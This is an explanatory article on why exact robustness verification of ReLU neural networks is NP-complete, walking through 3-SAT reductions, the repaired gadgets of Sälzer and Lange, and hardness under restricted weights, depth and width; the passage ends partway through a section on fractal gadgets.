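# Exact robustness verification of ReLU networks: why it is NP-complete, and what Softplus and other smooth activations make tractable

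## What does it mean to certify a neural network exactly?

A neural network classifier takes an input such as an image, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can change the output class. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the output class for a given input. Most research on these certificates concerns networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). For these networks, deciding exactly whether such a change exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. One response is to replace ReLU with Softplus, the smooth function (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), which approaches ReLU as the sharpness β grows.

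### Networks, margins and balls

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix $A$, a bias vector $b$ and an activation function $\sigma$. The layer maps an input $x$ to $\sigma(Ax + b)$. In a ReLU network, the activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, applied to each coordinate separately, and the last layer usually has no activation. The weights and biases are rational numbers, so the network has a finite description that an algorithm can read.

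Bollig gives a small example with three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

The last two terms add up to $x_2$, and the first adds $x_1 - x_2$ when $x_1 > x_2$ and zero otherwise. Each unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. The activation pattern records which units are on. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear. For example, when $x_1 > x_2 > 0$, the first two units are on, the third is off, and the output is $x_1$. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, and most of the difficulty of exact verification comes from how large that number can be.

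To turn the example into a classifier, let class A have the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and class B the constant score 1. The margin function $f$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, so if A is correct, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) - 1$. The classifier prefers the correct class to the rival when $f$ is positive, and a tie counts as a violation. With more than two classes, each rival has its own margin, and all of them must stay positive.

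The allowed perturbations form a ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input $x_0$. Most work uses one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 distance is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In high dimension, the same radius allows very different perturbations under the two norms. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 coordinates, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 allows every pixel to shift by 0.1 at once, which is an ℓ2 change of 2.8. An ℓ2 ball of the same radius allows one pixel to shift by 0.1, or all of them by less than 0.004 each.

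In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) treat verification as minimising the margin $f$ over the ball. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, the network is robust at $x_0$ within ε. The true distance to the decision boundary is the smallest distance at which some margin reaches zero. The certified radius is the distance up to which a certificate holds, and it cannot exceed the true distance.

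In the example, the margin at $x_0 = (3, 2)$ is 2. It can reach zero only if both coordinates fall to 1 or below. The point (1, 1) achieves this at the smallest distance from $x_0$ in either norm, so the true distance is 2 in ℓ∞ and √5, about 2.24, in ℓ2.

### Attacks, lower bounds and exact answers

An attack is a search for an input in the ball at which the margin is zero or negative. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input, and the true distance to the nearest such input is at most the distance to the one found. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists, since the search may have missed it. Li and colleagues recount that many defences that seemed to work against known attacks were later broken by attacks adapted to them, which was a large part of why researchers sought proofs instead.

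A certificate instead gives a lower bound on the true distance. In the example, the larger of two numbers cannot change by more than the ℓ2 distance moved, so a margin of 2 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 2. Multiplying the largest factors by which the two weight matrices can stretch a vector, roughly 1.85 and 1.73, gives a cruder bound of 3.2 on the slope of the margin, which certifies a radius of only about 0.62. Both certificates are correct, but neither shows that the network is robust at radius 2.1, although it is.

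Exact verification determines whether the ball of any given radius ε contains a violating input, so it confirms robustness at 2.1 and finds a violation at 2.3. Repeating the check while halving the interval between a safe radius and an unsafe one gives, to any desired precision, the true distance to the nearest violating input.

Exact verification is sound and complete. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has a violation in its ball, and complete if it also withholds a certificate only when a violation exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that never certifies anything is sound. The useful incomplete methods are sound and certify many robust inputs, but when they withhold a certificate, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. Some methods also weaken soundness by allowing a wrong certificate with a small probability, such as 0.1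 percent.

Li and colleagues describe the choice between complete and incomplete methods as a trade between scale and tightness. The complete methods in their survey all take exponential time in the worst case, though many did well in practice on networks of several thousand neurons. Incomplete methods replace the minimisation with an easier problem whose answer is a lower bound on the true minimum. This step is called relaxation, and the methods with looser relaxations reached larger networks. One family in their comparison bounds the curvature of the network and works only for networks without ReLU, such as Softplus networks.

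### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof of this kind.

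The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each joining three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, for instance

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d).

The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting a and d to true does. One pass through the formula is enough to check any assignment, so 3-SAT is in NP. Trying all assignments takes far longer, since 100 variables already have about 10³⁰ of them. If no assignment works, the formula is unsatisfiable, and nobody knows a kind of proof of this that stays short for every such formula. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is the complementary problem, which is in coNP.

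A polynomial-time reduction from problem X to problem Y quickly turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls 3-SAT the prototypical NP-complete problem, the one from which the others derive. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce 3-SAT to it. The definition of coNP-complete is the same, with coNP in place of NP.

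### Which question is NP-complete?

For a ReLU network with rational weights, deciding whether an ℓ∞ ball contains an input that violates robustness is NP-complete. Deciding whether the network is robust throughout the ball is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves the coNP-completeness result, which is equivalent to the NP-completeness result because the two problems have opposite yes/no answers.

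The hardness proof turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. Membership in NP requires a short proof of each violation, and Wurm uses the activation pattern as that proof. Given the pattern, the network, the ball and the violated condition all become linear inequalities, and linear programming determines in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them together. Using the violating input itself would require first showing that some violating input has a short description, because its coordinates are real numbers.

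The problem is also NP-hard for ℓ2 balls, which Wurm shows by adding ReLU layers in front of the network that map one kind of ball onto the other. The argument for membership in NP has to change, because an ℓ2 ball adds a quadratic constraint. For a fixed activation pattern, finding the nearest violating input means minimising a convex quadratic function under linear inequalities, which exact algorithms can do in polynomial time. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete in both norms.

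The literature is often imprecise on this point. Li and colleagues, for example, write that complete verification is NP-complete. Complete verifiers certify whether a property holds for every input, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) more precisely calls this question coNP-complete. The imprecision doesn't matter for running time, because a fast algorithm for either question also answers the other if we swap "yes" and "no".

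A violation of robustness always has a short proof. If every robust input also had a short proof of its robustness, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the two classes differ, any scheme of short, quickly checked certificates must miss some cases where a ReLU network is robust at an input. Similarly, if P differs from NP, every sound polynomial-time method for ReLU networks leaves some robust inputs uncertified.

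"Exact" also refers to an idealised network that computes with real numbers and never rounds. Computers do round, which can change the complexity of verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification with finite-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when specifications are written in terms of individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains both NP and coNP.

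### What NP-completeness implies

If P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but this does not settle the original problem. After that result, Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine, while Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as feeling that one "is not far".

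Whether P equals NP could matter less in practice than it sounds. Fortnow points out that even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

A problem can be NP-complete without requiring exponential time. Until recently, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. It was shown to be false in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, and OpenAI found one with an exponent of order $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. This is still very far from polynomial time. It also has little direct bearing on ReLU networks, because using a 3-SAT algorithm for verification requires translating the network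 into a formula, which may multiply the number of variables. Fortnow gives the same reason for the lack of any gain on some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. However, lower bounds on the running time of verification that relied on the hypothesis are no longer justified.

This has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the solvers already in use.

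NP-completeness concerns how worst-case difficulty grows with network size, so it does not make any particular network hard to verify. A small network, or one with few units that can switch within the ball, may be easy. But the hard cases may not be rare exceptions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* cites work by Soltanalian on networks in which rounded Gaussian noise perturbs every weight and bias independently. Such noise should remove any hardness that depends on a delicate arrangement of weights, yet Soltanalian proved a limit on the expected speed of any sound and complete verifier in that setting.

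## Why is the exact question NP-complete for ReLU networks?

The theorem goes back to *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and argued in an appendix that the problem it solves is NP-complete. That problem, known as reachability, is to decide whether some input to a given network satisfies one list of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. Reachability is slightly more general than robustness. For robustness in ℓ∞, the input inequalities are $x_{0,i} - \varepsilon \le x_i \le x_{0,i} + \varepsilon$, which define the ball around $x_0$, and the only output inequality is $f(x) \le 0$, which defines a violation.

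Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired a gap in the original proof's argument for membership in NP and a mistake in its argument for hardness. They saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself.

### Membership in NP

Sälzer and Lange use the same short proof of a violation as Wurm, the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU unit.

To check the pattern, introduce a variable for the output of every unit. Let $z$ be the weighted sum that enters a unit and $y$ the unit's output. The equation $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is not linear, but the pattern allows us to replace it:

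- if the unit is on, write $z \ge 0$ and $y = z$;
- if the unit is off, write $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$.

Since $z$ is a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs, all of these conditions are linear. Together with the inequalities for the ball and the condition $f(x) \le 0$, they form a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the original question, so the check takes polynomial time.

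Any solution of this linear program contains a violating input, because its values are the ones the network computes on that input. Conversely, running the network on a violating input produces a pattern whose linear program has a solution. When $z = 0$, the unit can count as either on or off, since both cases give $y = 0$.

In the earlier example, with the margin $\max(x_1, x_2) - 1$ and a ball around (3, 2), the units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The pattern on, on, off requires $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge 0$ and reduces the margin to $x_1 - 1$. If the ball has an ℓ∞ radius of 2.5, $x_1$ can fall to 0.5 and $x_2$ to −0.5. The point (0.8, 0.7) is therefore in the ball, fits the pattern and has a margin of −0.2, so this one pattern is enough to prove that a violation exists.

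For a radius of 1.5, every point in the ball has $x_1 \ge 1.5$ and $x_2 \ge 0.5$. Six of the eight patterns have the second unit off or the third unit on, which forces $x_2 \le 0$, so they contain no point in the ball. The other two allow a violation only if $x_1 \le 1$, which is also impossible in the ball. The network is therefore robust at this radius, but showing this by checking patterns meant ruling out all eight, whereas a single pattern that allowed a violation would have been enough to answer "yes".

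The argument extends easily to several rival classes if the proof also includes the rival whose margin reaches zero. If ties did not count as violations, the last condition would be the strict inequality $f(x) < 0$, which ordinary linear programs do not allow. It is then enough to minimise $f$ under the other conditions and check whether the minimum is negative. Sälzer and Lange prove membership in NP for every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, using a proof that lists the piece each unit uses. They note that this also covers convolutional networks with ReLU and pooling layers.

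They also consider a second route, in which the on/off choice becomes a variable $t$ that must equal 0 or 1. The conditions

$$z = y - s, \quad y, s \ge 0, \quad y \le M(1 - t), \quad s \le M t$$

force the unit to be on when $t = 0$ and off when $t = 1$, provided that $M$ is larger than any value $z$ can take in either direction. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, and deciding whether such a program has a solution is also in NP. This route needs a bound $M$ for every unit, which exists if the inputs are bounded. In a robustness question the ball bounds them, but a general reachability question may not.

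### Why a guessed input needs a bound on its digits

Katz and colleagues instead used the violating input as the proof. Checking it takes time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of digits in the input, but they did not limit how many digits a violating input might need.

Rounding the input does not obviously help, because the violating inputs may be isolated points and rounding could miss them all. We also can't assume that some violating input has finitely many digits. For example, neither real solution of $x^2 = 2$ has finitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange point out that without a bound on the number of digits, the argument does not even show that a computer could list the "yes" cases one by one, because a computer cannot guess an arbitrary real number.

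For ReLU networks, the bound follows from the proof by activation patterns. If a pattern's linear program has a solution, its solutions inside a ball form a bounded region with flat faces, which has at least one corner. A corner is the unique solution of a system of linear equations, one for each unknown, taken from the inequalities that hold there with equality. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate of the corner is a ratio of two determinants. With $k$ unknowns and integer coefficients of at most $b$ bits, each determinant has at most about $k(b + \log_2 k)$ bits. This is polynomial in $k$ and $b$, and comes to about 42,000 bits for 1,000 unknowns and 32-bit coefficients.

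Sälzer and Lange use a standard theorem on linear programs with rational coefficients to reach the same conclusion for reachability in general. If a violating input exists, then one of polynomial length also exists. With this step added, the proof that Katz and colleagues had in mind is valid.

The argument for the bound took some time to appear. In an earlier version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange used activation patterns to avoid the question of a bound, and wrote that they knew of no argument for one. They also noted that a journal version of *Reluplex*, published while their own paper was in press, corrected the hardness proof but still lacked the bound.

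### Turning a formula into a network

To prove hardness, we need a quick way to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that can produce a certain output exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues built the network from gadgets, small pieces that each perform one logical operation. The inputs stand for the variables of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose for now that the inputs can take only these two values.

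The "not" gadget computes $1 - x$, which swaps 0 and 1.

The "or" gadget takes the three literals of a clause and computes

$$\mathrm{or}(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the unit receives 0 or a negative number, so it outputs 0 and the gadget outputs exactly 1. The gadget needs the ReLU unit because a plain sum would count a clause with three true literals three times, which could hide the failure of another clause.

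The "and" gadget adds the outputs of all the "or" gadgets. With $m$ clauses, the total is $m$ exactly when every clause is true.

Sälzer and Lange illustrate the construction with the formula

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

The assignment (0, 1, 1, 0) makes X1 and X2 true and the other two variables false. Every clause then contains a true literal, so the network outputs 3. For (1, 0, 1, 0), the second clause fails because X0 and X2 are true and X1 is false, so the output is 2. The output can equal 3 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

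Some of the gadgets pass values on without applying ReLU, so the network is not yet a pure ReLU network. Two ReLU units can replace each unit that has no activation, because $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ for every number $z$.

### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

The construction does not work as it stands because the inputs of a real network can take any value. If every input is 1/2, each literal also has the value 1/2, whether or not it is negated, so every clause adds up to 1.5. Every "or" gadget then outputs 1, and the network outputs $m$ even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

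Linear inequalities on the inputs cannot exclude such points. If two points satisfy a list of linear inequalities, every point on the line segment between them does too, so a list that allows both 0 and 1 also allows 1/2. The network itself has to detect the intermediate values, and it uses the "bool" gadget to do this.

Katz and colleagues chose a small number ε (here a tolerance, not the radius of a ball), restricted each input to the interval from 0 to 1, and added a gadget that computes

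$$\mathrm{bool}_\varepsilon(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon).$$

They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and called it straightforward to show that this holds only for $x$ within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that this claim is false. If $x = 2\varepsilon$ and ε is small, both terms are zero, so the result is 0 and meets the requirement, even though $x$ is more than ε away from both 0 and 1.

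If ε is at most 1/2, every $x$ in [0, 1] satisfies the upper limit of ε on the gadget's output. The first term is positive only for $x$ below ε and the second only for $x$ above 1 − ε, so they are never positive together, and neither exceeds ε. The gadget distinguishes the ends of the interval from the middle, but its output is largest at the ends and zero in the middle.

This gap makes the original reduction incorrect. For every formula, the point with all inputs at 1/2 passes the test and gives the output $m$, so the answer to the reachability question is "yes" even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

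Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

$$\mathrm{bool}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

and required the result to be exactly 0. The two ReLU terms add up to $|x - \tfrac12|$, the distance from $x$ to 1/2. The result is zero only when that distance is 1/2, which means that $x$ is 0 or 1. The table compares the two gadgets, with ε = 0.1 for the original.

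| $x$ | Original gadget (must lie in [0, 0.1]) | Repaired gadget (must equal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, passes | 0, passes |
| 0.05 | 0.05, passes | −0.05, fails |
| 0.2 | 0, passes | −0.2, fails |
| 0.5 | 0, passes | −0.5, fails |
| 1 | 0.1, passes | 0, passes |

With one repaired gadget attached to each input, only true/false assignments pass, so the argument for 0/1 inputs applies. The network is quick to construct and its size is proportional to the formula's, so reachability is NP-hard. Bollig presents the repaired reduction in lecture notes, using the same example formula but numbering the variables from 1.

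Sälzer and Lange found a related error in another published proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, which used the sign of a number to represent true and false. This fails because the sign of a sum can depend on the size of the numbers as well as their signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but −3 + 2 = −1 while −1 + 2 = 1.

### From reachability to robustness

The repaired reduction imposes $n + 1$ conditions on the output, where $n$ is the number of variables. Every "bool" gadget must output 0, and the clause total must be $m$. In a robustness question there is only one condition, that a single margin reaches zero somewhere in a ball. Sälzer and Lange give a second construction that combines all the conditions into one number, using one hidden layer and one output:

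$$y(x) = \sum_{i} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| - \sum_{j} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - s_j(x)\bigr).$$

Here $s_j(x)$ is the sum of the literals in clause $j$, where a variable counts as $x_i$ and its negation as $1 - x_i$. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units and each clause takes one, so the hidden layer has $2n + m$ units. The example has four variables and three clauses, which makes 11 units.

Let every input lie between 0 and 1. Each absolute value is then at most 1/2, and the clause terms can only reduce the total, so $y$ never exceeds $n/2$. It equals $n/2$ exactly when every absolute value is 1/2 and every clause term is zero. The first condition makes every input 0 or 1. The second makes the literals of each clause add up to at least 1, which for 0/1 inputs means that each clause contains a true literal. So $y$ reaches $n/2$ exactly at the satisfying assignments.

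The inputs between 0 and 1 form a cube, which is the same set as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point (1/2, …, 1/2). Consider a classifier with two classes, where class A has the constant score $n/2$ and class B has the score $y(x)$. The margin of A over B is

$$g(x) = \frac n2 - y(x).$$

At the centre, the absolute values are zero and every clause adds up to 1.5, so $y$ is 0, the margin is $n/2$, and the classifier chooses A. The classifier is robust at the centre within radius 1/2, meaning it chooses A throughout the ball, if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-hard, and since the problem is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

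For the example formula, $n/2 = 2$, and the margin is as follows at four points of the cube:

| Point | Sum of $\lvert x_i - \tfrac12\rvert$ | Clause sums | Clause terms | $y$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2, 2, 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

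The second point is a true/false assignment, but it fails a clause. The third satisfies every clause sum, but X3 is undecided. Only the last point meets both requirements, and the margin reaches zero there. Each clause rules out two of the cube's 16 corners, and no corner fails more than one clause, so the margin is 1 at six corners and 0 at the other ten.

The point (1, 0, 1, 0) also shows how an attack can fail. Moving $x_0$, $x_1$ or $x_2$ slightly into the cube lowers the penalty for the failed clause but lowers the sum of the absolute values by the same amount, so the margin does not change. Moving $x_3$ increases the margin. A search that follows the slope of $g$ therefore cannot descend from this point, even though changing $x_0$ from 1 to 0 gives the satisfying assignment (0, 0, 1, 0). Along that path the margin stays at 1 until $x_0$ reaches 1/2, then falls to 0.

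### How far the hardness extends

Suppose that each clause has three different variables, a restriction under which 3-SAT remains NP-complete. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the margin is at least 1 everywhere in the cube. The construction therefore doesn't depend on detecting a margin of exactly zero, which no trained network would produce.

To see this, take any point in the cube and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded point fails some clause. Let $d$ be the total distance by which the three variables of that clause moved. Before rounding, the literals of the clause added up to $d$, so the clause contributes $1 - d$ to the margin if $d$ is below 1. The three variables contribute $d$, because each falls short of the maximum distance from 1/2 by the amount it moved. Together the clause and its variables contribute at least 1, and nothing else in the margin is negative,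 so the margin is at least 1.

The smallest margin in the ball is therefore 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 if it is not. Subtracting 1/2 from the margin turns every tie into a clear violation, so the result does not depend on how ties are treated. An algorithm that always approximated the smallest margin with an error below 1/2 would also solve 3-SAT. A gap remains after small changes to the network, such as replacing each ReLU with a sufficiently sharp Softplus.

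The question is no easier for smaller balls. If $u$ ranges over a ball of radius ε around 0, then $x_i = \tfrac12 + u_i/(2\varepsilon)$ ranges over the whole cube. Building this rescaling into the first layer gives an equally hard question at radius ε, but makes that layer's weights larger by a factor of $1/(2\varepsilon)$. The hardness therefore holds at any fixed radius, as long as the weights are not bounded.

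Wurm's proof reaches robustness through a chain of other problems, including whether two networks compute the same function. The last step produces a ball of infinite radius, which contains every possible input. The direct construction, which uses a cube, shows that the problem is just as hard for a finite ball.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Inside the cube, the margin is the sum of two parts:

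$$g(x) = \Bigl(\frac n2 - \sum_i \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right|\Bigr) + \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - s_j(x)\bigr).$$

Each part is easy to minimise alone. The first is zero at every corner of the cube. The second is zero at the centre and convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Finding a point where both parts are zero is equivalent to solving 3-SAT.

So whether a kink causes difficulty depends on which way it bends the margin. The clause units bend it upwards, and linear programming can handle a network in which every kink does so. The absolute values bend it downwards. At $x_i = \tfrac12$, the first part of the margin falls in both directions, and a search for the minimum has to choose one, which determines whether the variable is true or false.

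Once we make that choice for every variable, each absolute value is linear on the remaining part of the cube, so the margin is convex there and a linear program finds its minimum. The example needs at most 16 linear programs, one for each assignment, although 11 units could have up to 2,048 activation patterns. In general, $n$ variables have $2^n$ combinations, and we can't make the choices one at a time because of the clauses. In the example, making X2 true satisfies the first and third clauses but removes one of the three ways to satisfy the second.

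The same count explains which networks are easy. A network with no kinks needs only one linear program. Sälzer and Lange point out that reachability also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is. Ten units, for example, need at most 1,024 linear programs, one for each activation pattern.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLU units, and so up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. They reported that simply splitting every unit into its two cases does show this exponential growth in practice, and works only for very small networks. A faster exact method has to avoid most of the splits, either by showing that a unit cannot switch within the ball or by ruling out many patterns at once.

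## How simple can a network be and still be hard to verify?

The last construction in the hardness proof has only one hidden layer, but it needs an input for every variable of the formula and a few particular weights. It therefore doesn't show that exact verification is hard for networks with other weights, narrower layers or fewer inputs. Verification stays hard under most of these restrictions, and the ones that make it easy are severe.

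### Restricting the weights

Sälzer and Lange proved that the choice of weights hardly matters. For any positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$, reachability is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is $-c$, $0$ or $d$. Their proof lets $c$ and $d$ determine which numbers stand for true and false. The gadget

$$\mathrm{disc}(x) = d - c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-cx) - c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(dx)$$

uses only the permitted values and equals zero at exactly two points, $x = 1/c$ (true) and $x = -d/c^2$ (false). Chains of units that multiply by $-c$ produce the other constants the network needs. The resulting networks have eight layers, however long the formula is.

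Some units in these networks have no activation. A pair of ReLU units can replace each one, but this requires the negative of every weight, so the weights stay within the permitted values only if $c = d$. That case covers ReLU networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. Some engineers round weights to these values to save memory, but this does not make exact verification easy in general.

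Removing connections doesn't remove the hardness either. Reachability remains NP-hard if each ReLU unit has only one input with a non-zero weight, as long as the network also has units without an activation. In the proof, the ReLU units only force each variable to be 0 or 1, and linear conditions on the outputs check the clauses. In a pure ReLU network, two inputs with non-zero weights per unit are enough for NP-hardness.

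### One hidden layer and a ball of any size

In the previous section's reduction, shrinking the ball made the first-layer weights larger. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives a different reduction that avoids this. It starts from Positive Cut, an NP-complete graph problem. Each edge of a graph has an integer weight, which may be negative, and the problem is to decide whether the vertices can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

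The network has one input $x_i$ for each vertex and two ReLU units for each edge, which together compute an absolute value:

$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

If some vertices have the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, $\varphi$ is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. For example, in a triangle with $w_{12} = 2$, $w_{13} = -1$ and $w_{23} = -3$, separating vertex 1 from the other two cuts the edges of weight 2 and −1, so $\varphi(1, 0, 0) = 1$.

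Values strictly between −ε and ε cannot make $\varphi$ positive unless some split has positive weight. Let every $x_i$ lie between −ε and ε, and move a threshold $t$ from −ε to ε. Each $t$ splits the vertices into those with $x_i$ above $t$ and the rest. The edge $ij$ runs between the two groups only while $t$ is between $x_i$ and $x_j$, an interval of length $|x_i - x_j|$. So $\varphi(x)$ is the integral over $t$ of the split's total weight, which cannot be positive if no split has positive weight. If some split does, its weight is at least 1, and placing its two groups at ε and −ε makes $\varphi$ at least 2ε.

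A classifier with the margin $\varepsilon - \varphi(x)$ is therefore robust in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around 0 exactly when no split has a positive weight. The radius appears only in a bias, so the weights stay the same for smaller balls. Froese and colleagues prove hardness for every set of inputs that contains some small ball, so the difficulty doesn't come from the region's shape. They say the case of one hidden layer and one output was open before their paper, but Sälzer and Lange's construction had already settled it for a cube.

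### Packing an assignment into one number

All of these networks get wider as the formula or graph grows. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and a fixed width (the number of units in each hidden layer), so that only the depth can grow. Such a network is like a program, where the width limits how many numbers it can store at once and the depth is the number of steps. The problem is to decide whether some input makes the output zero.

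At width 1, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Each layer takes a single number $h$ and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ah + b)$, which either never decreases or never increases as $h$ grows. The whole network has the same property, so its smallest and largest outputs occur at the ends of the input interval, and evaluating the network at those two points solves the problem.

At larger widths, Bournez and colleagues store a whole truth assignment in the digits of one input. They write the input in base 4 and use the digit 1 for true and 3 for false:

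$$x = \frac{a_1}{4} + \frac{a_2}{4^2} + \dots + \frac{a_n}{4^n}, \qquad a_i \in \{1, 3\}.$$

With two variables, (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16, and (true, true) becomes 5/16.

Binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = \tfrac12$, and no continuous function can do that. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A function that reads the first digit can rise gradually in the gap:

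$$\mathrm{lead}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 8x - 3 & \tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac34 \\ 3 & x \ge \tfrac34. \end{cases}$$

Computing $4x - \mathrm{lead}(x)$ then removes the first digit and moves the others one place left. For 7/16, this gives 7/4 − 1 = 3/4, whose only digit is 3.

The network checks one clause at a time and stores two numbers, the input $x$ and a record $p$ of the clauses so far. To start a clause, it replaces $p$ with $3/4 + p/4$, which puts a 3 in front of the earlier digits to mark the clause as failed. It then reads the digits of $x$ one by one, moving each to the end so that $x$ returns to its original value. When it finds the first true literal in the clause, it removes the 3. The table shows this for the formula (a or not b) and (not a or b), with a true and b false.

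| Step | $x$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7/16 | 0 |
| Start clause 1 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read a (true) | 13/16 | 0 |
| Read b (false) | 7/16 | 0 |
| Start clause 2 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Read a (true) | 13/16 | 3/4 |
| Read b (false) | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The result is 3/4 because the assignment fails the second clause. For (true, true), the result is 0. In general, $p$ ends at zero exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. Two units do the current calculation and a third stores the number not in use, so width 3 is enough. Verification is therefore NP-complete at width 3 if we consider only inputs that encode assignments.

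### What the fractal gadget does

A robustness question allows every number between 0 and 1, including those that encode nothing, and such an input might produce a zero even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The repaired "bool" gadget solved the same problem for separate inputs, but it needed units for each variable. The fractal gadget checks all the digits at width 2. Its ideal version is the function

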